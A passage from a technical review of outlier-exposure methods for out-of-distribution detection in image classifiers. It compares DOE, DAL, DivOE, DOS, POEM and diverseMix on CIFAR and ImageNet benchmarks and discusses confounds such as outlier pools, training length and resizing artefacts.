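Under assumptions that include square, invertible weight matrices, the theory shows that the transformed data have a different distribution. That doesn't necessarily make the new distribution useful, since brightening every picture would also change the distribution. DOE also applies the same weight change to a whole batch, whereas DAL and DivOE search separately for each outlier.

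In the original experiments, DOE had a lower FPR95 than OE on all three datasets. With Tiny-ImageNet as the outlier pool for CIFAR, DOE had 5.15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.41% for OE, and 25.38% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.68%. On ImageNet, DOE had 59.83% and OE had 73.80%. The table compares ways of training on CIFAR-100.

| Training method | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| χ² ball | 46.93% |
| OE | 45.68% |
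| Adversarial changes to pixels | 45.24% |
| Wasserstein ball | 42.85% |
| The same constant added to all weights | 38.30% |
| Gaussian noise added to the weights | 32.78% |
| Uniform noise added to the weights | 32.50% |
| DOE | 25.38% |

The χ² ball only changes how much each existing outlier counts and, as one might expect, did slightly worse than OE. Adding random noise to the model's weights achieved 65% of DOE's improvement without searching for a worst case. Most of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the weights in almost any way, though the search adds another seven points.

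The choice of score may also have contributed. DOE uses the largest logit, while OE appears to use MSP. Wang, Ye and colleagues show that DOE separates the two kinds of data better than OE even when both use the largest logit. But in the DAL experiments, changing only OE's score, from MSP to the energy score, lowered its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 43.14% to 36.98%.

DOE's lead over OE on CIFAR-100 shrank in one later paper and reversed in another. It was 20 points in the original paper and 2 in the DAL paper, which has the same first author. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, DOE did 3 points worse than OE. They also used Tiny-ImageNet as the outlier pool, so the pool can't be the only reason for the difference. The baseline explains much of it, because their OE had a far lower FPR95 than the 45.68% in the DOE paper.

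The choice of pool matters a great deal when the novel data look similar to the training data. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, OE had an FPR95 of 53.55% with Tiny-ImageNet in the DOE paper and 29.40% with 80 Million Tiny Images in the DAL paper. That is a difference of 24 points, though other differences between the two set-ups may account for some of it. DOE lowered the first figure by only 12 points, and DAL lowered the second by 4.

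### Worst-case and feature-space methods since 2023

In *W-DOE* (Wasserstein Distribution-agnostic Outlier Exposure), Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) return to the problem that auxiliary outliers often fail to represent real OOD data. The name combines the two ideas in this section.

DAL's Wasserstein ball, like others, is centred on a finite sample rather than the true distribution, which may be a weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study training against adversarial attacks, where performance on new attacked inputs can get worse as training continues. They attribute this partly to centring the ball on a sample. They instead use a set of distributions that allows for both shifted inputs and sampling error, and measure the sampling error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A similar correction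 might help DAL when the outlier pool is small, but their experiments concern adversarial robustness and not OOD detection.

Other feature-space methods don't use an outlier pool. VOS, which influenced DAL's choice of feature space, models the features of each known class as a Gaussian and samples outliers from its low-density regions. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* builds on VOS by using the directions in which ID features vary least. For example, the features of song sparrow photographs might vary a lot along a direction related to pose and hardly at all along another. A short step in the second direction then gives features that are close to the sparrow cluster but that no sparrow photograph would have. This should produce harder outliers than a step of the same length in a random direction.

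The results so far suggest that real outliers are difficult to replace. In the DAL experiments on CIFAR-100, VOS had an FPR95 of 73.80%, not much better than the 78.61% for MSP without outliers and far behind the 43.14% for OE. *BOOD*, which turns its altered features into images before training on them, reports an average of 40.31% on the same known classes. This suggests that generated outliers have become much more useful since VOS, but it doesn't show that *BOOD* beats OE, because the test conditions may differ.

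## Whether diversity or informativeness matters more

Each method described so far changes both how hard and how varied the outliers are, and often the training loss as well, so its overall result can't show which change was responsible. To find out, researchers have to vary one property while holding the other fixed. Few experiments do this, and some presented as tests of diversity mainly vary hardness.

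The two properties play different roles in training. With an absent category, the loss on an outlier is $-\log p_{K+1}(x)$, and its slope with respect to the absent category's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{K+1}}\left(-\log p_{K+1}(x)\right) = -\left(1-p_{K+1}(x)\right)$$

The size of this slope equals the DOS hardness score, so a toy parrot scoring 0.90 has 90 times as much influence on that logit as a traffic cone scoring 0.01. Harder outliers therefore change the network more, and a more diverse set spreads those changes more widely over feature space.

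### Equal-sized subsets of one pool

To motivate DOS, Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a subset of TI-300K, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. They sorted the pool into six clusters, using features from a network pretrained on reduced-resolution ImageNet pictures, and drew three subsets of the same size:

- The greedy subset contains the outliers that the classifier most confidently mistakes for known classes.
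- The uniform subset draws evenly from all six clusters.
- The biased subset comes from a single cluster.

The uniform and biased subsets are the same size but differ in spread, and neither favours hard outliers. The network trained on the uniform subset had a much lower FPR95. After training on the biased subset, more OOD images had scores close to those of ID images. This is good evidence that an extreme lack of variety hurts detection, but it isn't conclusive, because the chosen cluster might also have been unusually easy or unusually unlike the test sets. Repeating the experiment with each of the six clusters would test for this.

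The greedy and uniform subsets differ in both hardness and balance, but Jiang and colleagues compared only their balance. The nearly twofold imbalance they found in the greedy subset is much milder than that of a subset drawn from a single cluster. If the six clusters' shares fall in even steps, with the largest twice the smallest, the effective number of clusters (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) is 5.7, compared with 6 for the uniform subset and 1 for the single-cluster subset. The harm from using a single cluster is therefore little evidence of how much harm greedy sampling does.

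Six clusters are also very coarse for 300,000 pictures. If toy parrots and kites fall into the same cluster, a greedy subset with thousands of parrots and no kites can still look balanced.

### Random, greedy and clustered sampling with the same loss

A more direct comparison uses the absent-category loss throughout and changes only how the method picks outliers. NTOM picks them greedily, DOS takes the hardest from each cluster, and Share picks them at random. Jiang and colleagues ran all three on CIFAR-100 with two outlier pools and on the benchmark with ten ImageNet classes, where they also fine-tuned CLIP. They included the same three sampling rules in a further test with the energy loss. The table gives average FPR95.

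| Test | Loss | Random | Greedy | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | Absent category | 39.9% | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | Absent category | 7.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Absent category | 28.48% | 52.55% | 20.71% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, CLIP | Absent category | 5.66% | 7.44% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | Energy | 37.72% | 84.68% | 29.43% |

Greedy sampling did worse on average than random sampling in every row. The gap with ImageNet-RC is too small to mean much. Greedy sampling was slightly better there on house numbers, textures and cropped scenes, and its average was worse only because of the Places365 scenes (29.1% compared with 23.9%). The other gaps are larger, and with the energy loss greedy sampling had an AUROC of 52.44%, barely better than guessing.

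On the ten-class benchmark, greedy sampling's AUROC was only about one point lower than random sampling's (94.62% versus 95.75%), but its FPR95 was 24 points higher. The greedy network ranked most OOD images below most ID images, yet more than half of the OOD images scored high enough to be accepted as ID. The threshold for FPR95 depends on the 5% of ID images with the lowest scores, so FPR95 can be poor even when AUROC is high.

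Comparing DOS with greedy sampling is the best available test of diversity at a fixed level of hardness. The outliers DOS picked were about as hard as the greedy ones but much more varied, and its FPR95 was 26 points lower with TI-300K, 5 points lower with ImageNet-RC and 32 points lower on the ten-class benchmark. How often the candidates are ranked may also contribute. DOS ranks them for every batch, while NTOM ranks them once per epoch, so some of NTOM's picks may no longer be hard by the end of an epoch.

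The size of the pool mattered much more for greedy sampling than for DOS. When Jiang and colleagues cut the ten-class pool to a quarter, FPR95 rose from 52.55% to 66.21% with greedy sampling and from 20.71% to 21.97% with DOS. A smaller pool contains fewer kinds of hard outlier, so greedy sampling probably kept returning to the same ones. (The results for random sampling at these pool sizes look unreliable, because three of the four figures also appear in the rows for other methods.)

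### Why greedy sampling did so badly

ID images in the pool are one possible cause. TI-300K comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and greedy sampling would pick these first. This fits the small gap with ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates. However, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.6% with greedy sampling and 75.1% with random sampling, so the network can't have learned to reject many valid images.

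The length of training may matter more than either diversity or informativeness. In the DivOE experiments, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned working classifiers for ten epochs and used the energy loss for both random and greedy sampling. The table gives FPR95.

| Known classes | Random | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.15% | 17.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.86% | 27.58% |
| ImageNet | 66.94% | 66.32% |

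Here greedy sampling was slightly better each time. The difference was smaller than the variation between runs on the CIFAR datasets, and real but very small on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues instead trained their CIFAR networks from scratch for 100 epochs. A network that starts out training only on the outliers it currently finds hardest may never learn to reject the easy ones, whereas an already trained classifier gives many of them low confidence. The outlier pools also differed, so training length is only a plausible explanation.

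Neither set of results shows a substantial benefit from greedy sampling when the loss stays the same. This weakens the original case for greedy sampling, because when NTOM beat OE by 12 points in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, only NTOM used an absent category.

### Fewer clusters, and the missing test

The number of clusters in DOS controls how strongly it enforces variety. Jiang and colleagues found that detection got steadily worse as they reduced this number below 64, which is the number of ID images per batch. This supports the case for diversity, but they don't state how many outliers each cluster supplied when there were fewer clusters. If each supplied several, so that the total stayed at 64, a single cluster would amount to greedy sampling within the batch, and the test would isolate the effect of variety. If each still supplied one, the network trained on fewer outliers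 as well as less varied ones.

On the ten-class benchmark, with the same loss, K-means and spherical K-means clustering beat random sampling's FPR95 of 28.48%. Agglomerative clustering and K-means++ seeding did worse than random sampling but better than greedy sampling.

Taking the hardest outlier from each cluster beat random sampling only when the clusters were good. With poor clusters, it did worse than ignoring hardness. Selecting for hardness therefore seems to hurt performance in a way that good clusters can offset.

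Sorting the results for CIFAR-100 with TI-300K by the two properties shows what is missing.

| | No selection for hardness | Hardest outliers selected |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 39.9% (random) | 50.2% (greedy) |
| One outlier per cluster | Not tested | 24.4% (DOS) |

The missing method would take a random outlier from each of the 64 clusters. If its FPR95 were about 24%, clustering would explain the whole gain and DOS could drop its hardness score. If its FPR95 were about 40%, clustering would help only in combination with hard outliers. The uniform subset from the motivating study comes closest, but it used six fixed clusters, and Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with DOS. K-means++ seeding would also be such a method if its far-apart starting points were used as the training outliers. But the paper lists it as a clustering algorithm, so DOS presumably still took the hardest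 picture from each cluster.

A random sample contains each kind of picture in proportion to its share of the pool, so it is fairly varied when the pool is. Its main weakness is that rare kinds seldom appear. Random sampling therefore doesn't test low diversity either, and comparing it with greedy sampling means comparing easier, more varied outliers with harder, less varied ones.

DOS's results also vary across the individual test sets. With TI-300K as the outlier pool, two thirds of its gain over random sampling came from two scene datasets, iSUN and resized LSUN. With the same pool, the three methods that favour hard outliers (DOS, NTOM and POEM) did worse on Places365, with an FPR95 of 59.5% to 60.9%, compared with 53.2% to 54.9% for the three that sample at random (Share, OE and the energy loss). With ImageNet-RC, DOS was the best of the six on Places365, so the ranking on that test set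 depends on the outlier pool.

### Tests of diversity that mainly vary hardness

Zhu and colleagues also begin with a motivating experiment, comparing five groups of outliers that they say differ in diversity. They ranked the Tiny-ImageNet pictures by POEM's boundary score, put the 40,000 easiest in every group, and added 10,000 harder ones. The first group got the 10,000 hardest in the pool, and the others got pictures from ranks 10,000 to 20,000, 30,000 to 40,000, 40,000 to 50,000 and 50,000 to 60,000. A network fine-tuned with the energy loss detected OOD data best with the first group.

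This experiment tests hardness, because the five groups are the same size, share four fifths of their pictures, and differ only in how hard the remaining fifth is. The first group spans the widest range of hardness, but it contains none of the pictures ranked between 10,000 and 60,000. Zhu and colleagues call it the most diverse because it also covers the areas of the others, but they didn't measure how many kinds of content each group covered. The experiment therefore supports adding some hard outliers to a mostly easy set, which neither greedy nor random sampling does.

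A second experiment varied the share of outliers that DivOE changes by gradient steps. Zhu and colleagues describe changing every outlier as pursuing only informativeness, and changing half as pursuing diversity. The table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-100, which was 27.67% for OE.

| Share changed | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.57% | 23.54% | 24.77% |
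| 25% | 26.21% | 24.21% | 25.36% |
| 50% | 29.06% | 24.80% | 24.94% |
| 100% | 30.52% | 43.21% | 49.69% |

Changing every outlier was worse than Outlier Exposure (OE) at every radius. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 22.05% with every outlier changed, 11.66% with half of them changed and 13.76% with OE. But accuracy on the known classes stayed nearly the same, so the changed outliers did not train the network to reject valid inputs.

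A lack of variety is only one possible reason. When DivOE changes every outlier, the network never trains on an ordinary one, and it may learn to reject images for the fine noise left by the gradient steps rather than for their unfamiliar content. Larger steps leave more noise, which would explain why the bottom row gets so much worse from left to right while the others don't. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when their classifier memorised the pattern in noisy images. Changing every outlier also halves the total weight on outliers in the loss as Zhu and colleagues print it, because it removes one of two equally weighted terms.

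The upper rows are more useful. In the loss as printed, the changed outliers carry the same total weight whether they make up a tenth or half of the batch. With a tenth, or about 13 hard pictures among 128, detection was as good as with 64 or slightly better. The network needs some hard outliers, but apparently not many at a time, as long as it also sees ordinary ones.

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues use "diversified" to describe a single set of outliers and "informative" to compare one set with another. They measure both by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Diversity is the MMD between two halves of the new outliers, as before, and informativeness is the MMD between the new outliers and the original ones.

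Neither measure captures the property it is supposed to. Pictures of television static would be far from the original outliers, but the network might reject them at once. The diversity measure also doesn't reveal the problem with greedy sampling, because two random halves of any large set are close together, so greedy picks score almost as high as random ones. On CIFAR-100, the score was 0.056 for NTOM, which samples greedily, and 0.059 for random outliers. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.049 and 0.052.

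### Different quantities called diversity

The methods' authors also mean different things by wider coverage, and none of the algorithms directly maximises the quantity its authors use to describe it.

| Method | Meaning of diversity or coverage | What the algorithm looks for |
|---|---|---|
| DOS | Average distance to the nearest chosen neighbour | The hardest outlier in each cluster |
| diverseMix | Semantic classes covered | Blends weighted towards the harder of two random outliers |
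| DivOE | MMD between two halves of the set | The highest outlier loss within a pixel radius |
| DAL | Distance from the pool to the furthest distribution covered | The highest outlier loss after a penalty for distance |

These quantities can give different results for the same change. Suppose a set contains 100 outliers from ten classes, each at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour. We add ten nearly identical kites, 0.2 apart and far from everything else. By the definition of Yao and colleagues, the set is now more diverse because it covers eleven classes. By the average distance used for DOS, it is less diverse, because that average falls from 1 to $(100\times1+10\times0.2)/110$, or 0.93. The MMD between two random halves would probably change little.

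DivOE and DAL both move each outlier separately towards a higher loss, and neither objective has a term that rewards differences between outliers. If ten cones and ten armchairs all had their highest reachable loss at the same point, both methods would move all twenty there. Any improvement from the search itself is therefore better evidence that hard outliers help than that varied ones do.

Among experiments that vary content, the best is still the one in which Yao and colleagues cut the number of outlier classes while keeping the number of pictures fixed. However, removing most of the classes also removes most of the hard ones, meaning those that resemble a known class. If the network gets worse, the cause could be the loss of diversity or the loss of hard outliers. Removing only the easy classes, and then only the hard ones, would separate the two.

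### The case for hard outliers

Hardness may still help, even though greedy sampling fails. Like greedy sampling, POEM favours outliers near the decision boundary, but it varies its picks. The table compares POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with that of random outliers under the same energy loss. The results come from the original experiments by Ming and colleagues and from later ones by Wang and colleagues (80 Million Tiny Images), Zhu and colleagues (Tiny-ImageNet) and Jiang and colleagues (the last two rows).

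| Outlier pool | Random | POEM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-RC, original | 19.25% | 15.14% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 36.28% | 34.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.86% | 26.50% |
| ImageNet-RC, later test | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| TI-300K | 37.7% | 55.7% |

POEM was better in four of the five tests, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and much worse in the fifth. It uses exploration as well as hardness to select outliers, so the gains can't be attributed to hardness alone. They suggest that hard outliers help when the selection rule keeps trying different ones.

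The mixing experiments separate diversity from informativeness more clearly. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary mixup and CutMix with diverseMix, which usually gives more weight to the harder of the two outliers it mixes. The table gives FPR95.

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| CutMix | 5.76% | 15.95% |
| Mixup with fixed random weights | 4.00% | 12.56% |
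| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary mixup lowered FPR95 by 3.7 points and the score-based weights lowered it by another 4.1. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 1.4 and 2.1 points. The method is presented as a way to increase diversity, but more than half of its gain on both datasets came from the score-based weights, which favour hard outliers. CutMix also combines two classes in one picture but made almost no difference, so adding new combinations isn't always enough.

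The score-based weights may also help by leaving more outliers nearly unmixed, whatever their hardness. If both versions use $\alpha = 2$ and the two outliers are equally hard, one picture makes up more than 90% of the blend in 20% of draws with diverseMix but in only 6% with ordinary mixup. Randomly swapping the scores while keeping the same parameters would show how much of the gain depends on hardness.

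Reversing DivOE's gradient steps is a cleaner test because it makes the outliers easier while keeping the original pictures, the step rule and the pixel radius the same. The reversal removed most of DivOE's benefit, so the direction of the steps matters. But searching harder adds little. Zhu and colleagues tried four adversarial attacks in turn, including a single-step one, and the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was between 24.20% and 25.58% with all four.

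DAL's results suggest the same, since its worst-case search still outperformed OE on CIFAR-100 when Wang and colleagues trained both for the same number of epochs.

DOS, DivOE and DAL all search for hard outliers locally, so they keep much of the pool's variety. DOS picks the hardest outlier in each cluster, DivOE searches within a small radius of each picture, and DAL searches near each outlier with a penalty proportional to distance. Greedy sampling ranks the whole pool in one list and can discard most of that variety. If this explanation is right, hardness and diversity are complements, and whichever is scarcer matters more. A varied pool of easy pictures needs harder outliers, which is where DivOE had its largest gains over OE. A selection rule that already favours hard pictures needs more variety, and adding clustering to such a rule produced the large improvement from NTOM to DOS.

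### Novelty that resembles the known classes

Most of these comparisons use textures, scenes and house numbers as OOD data, which are coarse-grained novelties for a CIFAR classifier. Fine-grained novelty is a separate reason to use outliers near the boundary. A new bird species lies close to the known ones in feature space, so a detector trained only on distant outliers can put the boundary too far out and still have a low training loss.

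But the hardest outliers in a pool aren't necessarily close to the known classes. Zhang and colleagues used a pool that contained no relatives of the known classes. In their tests, mining the hardest images made fine-grained detection worse, while blending in ID images with MixOE improved it.

Wang and colleagues ran three tests they call hard, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier pool. The OOD data were LSUN-Fix (scenes), ImageNet-Resize (ImageNet pictures, without the Tiny-ImageNet classes) and CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95.

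| Method | LSUN-Fix | ImageNet-Resize | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 1.75% | 6.76% | 29.40% |
| POEM | 1.24% | 6.56% | 35.11% |
| DAL | 1.39% | 5.60% | 25.45% |

Only the third test is still difficult for networks trained on outliers. POEM was slightly better than OE on the two easier tests but nearly six points worse on this one, even though it selects outliers near the boundary for training. The energy loss may be partly responsible, but these results can't settle that because they don't include the energy loss with random outliers. DAL did better than OE on all three tests.

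The contents of the pool can matter more than searching it for variety or hardness. The pool in Yao and colleagues' ImageNet experiments included many relatives of the known classes. With that pool, plain OE lowered near-OOD FPR95 by 11 points, and diverseMix, which adds both variety and hardness, did no better. For the bird classifier, this suggests collecting photographs of birds outside the 200 known species before choosing a sampling method.

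## How far the reported gains carry to other data and tests

Published scores alone are not enough to choose an outlier method, because much of the apparent ranking comes from differences between the experiments. On CIFAR-100, the best published FPR95 is 3.2% for DOS, 8.51% for diverseMix, 24.80% for DivOE and 29.68% for DAL. The scores for plain OE in the same experiments rise in the same order, from 10.0% to 19.54%, 27.67% and 43.14%.

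Dividing each score by its own OE baseline doesn't solve the problem. Measured this way, DOS removes 68% of OE's errors, diverseMix 56%, DAL 31% and DivOE 10%. But DAL's figure falls to 21% if OE is trained for as many epochs as DAL, and DOS's falls to 48% with the other outlier pool.

### POEM and OE in three papers

The papers on DOS, DivOE and DAL all use POEM and OE as baselines. The table gives the FPR95 of these two baselines on CIFAR-100, averaged first over all the test sets in each paper and then over only Textures, Places365 and iSUN, which all three papers use.

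| Experiments | Outlier pool | OE, all sets | POEM, all sets | OE, shared sets | POEM, shared sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS | TI-300K | 47.1% | 55.7% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| DOS | ImageNet-RC | 10.0% | 6.9% | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| DivOE | Tiny-ImageNet | 27.67% | 26.50% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| DAL | 80 Million Tiny Images | 43.14% | 34.77% | 50.9% | 46.0% |

POEM ranges from 8 points better than OE to 9 points worse, depending on the experiment. The choice of test sets explains part of the disagreement. OE scores 15 points better in the DivOE experiments than in the DAL experiments, but only 7 points better on the test sets that both use. POEM's small lead over OE in the DivOE experiments disappears on those shared sets.

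The outlier pool has a much larger effect. Jiang and colleagues used the same network, training schedule and test sets with both of their pools, and switching pools changed OE's FPR95 by 37 points and POEM's by 49. The tests in all three papers were about equally hard for networks trained without outliers. When scored with MSP, these networks had FPR95 values of 83.0%, 79.71% and 78.61%.

The networks and training schedules also differ. Jiang and colleagues trained a DenseNet from scratch with DOS, whereas the other two groups fine-tuned a Wide ResNet, for ten epochs with DivOE and 50 with DAL. The number of outliers per step ranged from 64 with DOS to 256 with DAL.

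Tuning was uneven too. Wang and colleagues chose DAL's settings by a grid search over five parameters, with 7,200 possible combinations of the values they list, but ran the rival methods with their authors' suggested settings. Jiang and colleagues ran every method with its default parameters, which may have been unfair to POEM because it ranks 400,000 candidates per epoch by default and TI-300K has only 300,000 pictures. POEM's accuracy on the known classes was only 63.4% with this pool, so its FPR95 of 55.7% may reflect unsuitable settings more than a flaw in Thompson sampling.

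Test sets with the same name can differ. Jiang and colleagues trimmed black borders from the cropped LSUN pictures to make the comparison fairer. Their network, trained without outliers, accepted 78.6% of the trimmed pictures with the MSP score, compared with 66.41% in the DivOE experiments. The two papers' MSP results on the other shared sets are within 4 points, so the borders may well have made the untrimmed pictures easier to detect.

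### Where DOS gains its advantage

An average can also hide which test sets produced a gain. The table splits the CIFAR-100 results for DOS with TI-300K by test set, measured in FPR95. All three sampling rules use the absent-category loss.

| Test set | Random | Greedy | DOS | Gain of DOS over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 27.8% | 28.4% | 13.1% | 14.7 |
| LSUN, cropped | 28.5% | 36.5% | 20.0% | 8.5 |
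| Textures | 47.7% | 52.5% | 34.9% | 12.8 |
| Places365 | 54.9% | 60.9% | 59.6% | −4.7 |
| LSUN, resized | 38.1% | 59.9% | 8.2% | 29.9 |
| iSUN | 42.2% | 62.7% | 10.3% | 31.9 |
| Average | 39.9% | 50.2% | 24.4% | 15.5 |

Two thirds of DOS's gain over random sampling comes from resized LSUN and iSUN. Without these two datasets, random sampling averages 39.7% and DOS 31.9%, so the gain falls by half, to 7.8 points. DOS's lead over greedy sampling, the main evidence that diversity helps at a fixed level of hardness, also falls by about half, from 25.8 to 12.7 points.

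DOS remains the best method on the other four sets. The energy loss with random outliers comes second there with 38.3%, 6.4 points behind.

The loss on Places365 is puzzling because resized LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all contain scenes. If DOS had made the network better at recognising scenes as unfamiliar, it should have helped on all three. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, sea and bridge, so some Places365 pictures arguably show known classes, and a good detector might correctly accept them.

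With ImageNet-RC as the pool, the two sets have the opposite effect, and leaving them out raises the average gain of DOS from 4.4 to 6.6 points. OE, the energy loss, POEM and all three sampling rules wrongly accept at most 0.1% of resized LSUN and iSUN, so DOS has almost no room to improve on them. Its gain comes from house numbers (14.5% to 4.0%), Textures (6.5% to 2.3%) and Places365 (23.9% to 12.7%). DOS therefore does have an advantage on these benchmarks, but the published size of that advantage depends heavily on how the two sets of scenes interact with the pool.

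### Traces of resizing

CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so researchers have to crop or shrink larger photographs before using them as OOD data. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made two versions of the 10,000 LSUN test photographs: a cropped version, with a random 32-by-32 patch from each photograph, and a resized version, with each whole photograph shrunk to that size. They did the same with Tiny-ImageNet. Other studies adopted these sets, including *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), which compares detection methods across datasets.

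Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) reported in *CSI* that the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets contain noise from faulty image operations, and made corrected versions. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) illustrates the same artefacts. A detector can flag a picture of a bedroom because of this noise, without recognising the bedroom.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) measured how much the shrinking method matters by shrinking the LSUN test photographs in four ways and leaving everything else unchanged. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. The other three methods combine neighbouring pixels and leave fewer such traces. The table gives FPR95 for a CIFAR-100 network trained without outliers.

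| Detection method | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Energy | 52.4% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| Gram matrices | 38.7% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| AMP | 51.1% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 71.8% |

The choice of resizing method changes which detection method performs best. Gram matrices, a score that looks for unusual correlations between features, leads by 12 points with nearest-neighbour resizing, while AMP, the method the paper proposes, is best with the other three. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the FPR95 of Gram matrices rose from 1.8% with nearest-neighbour resizing to between 46% and 49% with the others. According to the paper, the nearest-neighbour images are the most similar to the standard resized LSUN set.

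That experiment didn't use auxiliary outliers, but the published results for OE suggest that such outliers make the problem worse. The table compares FPR95 on CIFAR-100 across outlier pools. The first two columns come from the DivOE experiments, the next two from the DOS experiments and the last from the DAL experiments.

| Test set | No outliers, MSP | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-RC | TI-300K | 80 Million Tiny Images |
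|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 83.28% | 0.07% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 47.97% |
| LSUN, resized | 83.06% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 45.7% | Not tested |
| Places365 | 82.31% | 77.42% | 30.9% | 54.7% | 54.30% |
| Textures | 82.90% | 54.11% | 8.8% | 57.0% | 50.39% |

The scene datasets iSUN, resized LSUN and Places365 are about equally hard for a network trained without auxiliary outliers. When Tiny-ImageNet supplies the outliers, the network makes almost no mistakes on iSUN and resized LSUN but still accepts 77% of Places365 images as in-distribution. Differences in content can hardly explain this gap.

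Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-RC both consist of ImageNet photographs reduced in size. The network probably learns to recognise traces of the resizing and finds similar traces in the test pictures. With the two pools from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection with a different origin, the network misses nearly half of iSUN. Tack and colleagues don't name iSUN among the faulty sets, so these results are the only evidence here that it belongs with them.

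The cropped and resized versions of LSUN come from the same photographs, but their error rates differ widely. Zhu and colleagues tested both with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes. Without outlier training, it wrongly accepted 20.89% of the resized pictures and 91.26% of the cropped ones. The energy score wrongly accepted more of the resized pictures (81.01%) than the cropped ones (35.69%). Resizing traces can't account for the whole difference, because cropping also changes what a picture shows, and a small patch of a bedroom may contain only wall.

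Networks detect such traces easily. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers trained three networks to identify which web-scale collection a photograph came from. They then shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Accuracy was 84% to 87% on the original photographs and 88% to 89% on these differences, which contain little except the effects of resizing.

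For these reasons, the near-zero error rates on iSUN and resized LSUN are poor evidence that a network recognises new content. The large gains of DOS with TI-300K are harder to interpret, because random outliers from that pool don't bring the error rate near zero on these two sets. Clustering might have selected more pictures with unusual fine detail, or the network trained with DOS might have learned something more useful about the scenes. Testing the same networks on the corrected LSUN pictures would help to distinguish these explanations.

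Wang and colleagues used a corrected version, LSUN-Fix, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. DAL and OE both had an FPR95 below 2%, but the energy score had only 6.42% without any outliers, so the test left little room for improvement. In the anchoring experiment, the same score had an FPR95 of 32% to 35% on LSUN pictures shrunk by the three smoother methods. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough that the two sets of pictures may not be comparable.

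A bird classifier might learn to accept or reject pictures according to which software resized them. A team that trains its own classifier can reduce this risk by using the same resizing code for known-class images, auxiliary outliers and test images.

### Content shared by the pool and the tests

Even with identical image processing, a test is weaker evidence that a network can detect unfamiliar content if the outlier pool contains similar pictures. ImageNet has classes for churches, libraries and seashores, which also appear in scene datasets. It also has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, and Textures has categories called "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed". Training on ImageNet outliers therefore exposes a network to some of the content that is supposed to be unfamiliar in the test.

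This overlap could favour methods that select for diversity. If a pool contains a few pictures of churches, DOS is more likely than random sampling to train on one, because it can group them in their own cluster. This helps when new inputs resemble rare pictures in the pool, but it isn't evidence that DOS would help with content the pool lacks.

The filters in these experiments mostly remove known classes from the pool, not classes that overlap with the test data. Wang and colleagues removed pictures whose labels matched the ID classes, which leaves in any churches or honeycombs. Jiang and colleagues separated ten ID classes from the other 990 ImageNet classes, which likewise keeps the pool apart from the ID data but not from the test data. For CIFAR-100 they describe no filtering of their own. Only Zhang and colleagues, in their MixOE experiments, removed everything related to their OOD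 data. They didn't test DOS, DivOE or DAL, so the effect of such a filter on those methods is unknown.

One of the pools, 80 Million Tiny Images, has also become hard to obtain because its creators withdrew it over offensive content. Jiang and colleagues used the smaller TI-300K for that reason. Other teams may be unable to repeat the DAL experiments with the original pool.

The SCOOD benchmark is meant to remove several of these shortcuts at once. Its creators sorted pictures by content instead of by source, so a cat picture from Tiny-ImageNet counts as ID data if cats are a known class. They also removed resizing artefacts. The table gives results listed in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, with Tiny-ImageNet as the outlier pool for the two methods that use one.

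| Method | Uses outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | No | 50.03% | 83.83% | 81.66% | 79.31% |
| OE | Yes | 50.53% | 88.93% | 80.06% | 78.46% |
| UDG | Yes | 36.22% | 93.78% | 75.45% | 79.63% |
| AMP | No | 36.82% | 92.40% | 70.34% | 82.22% |

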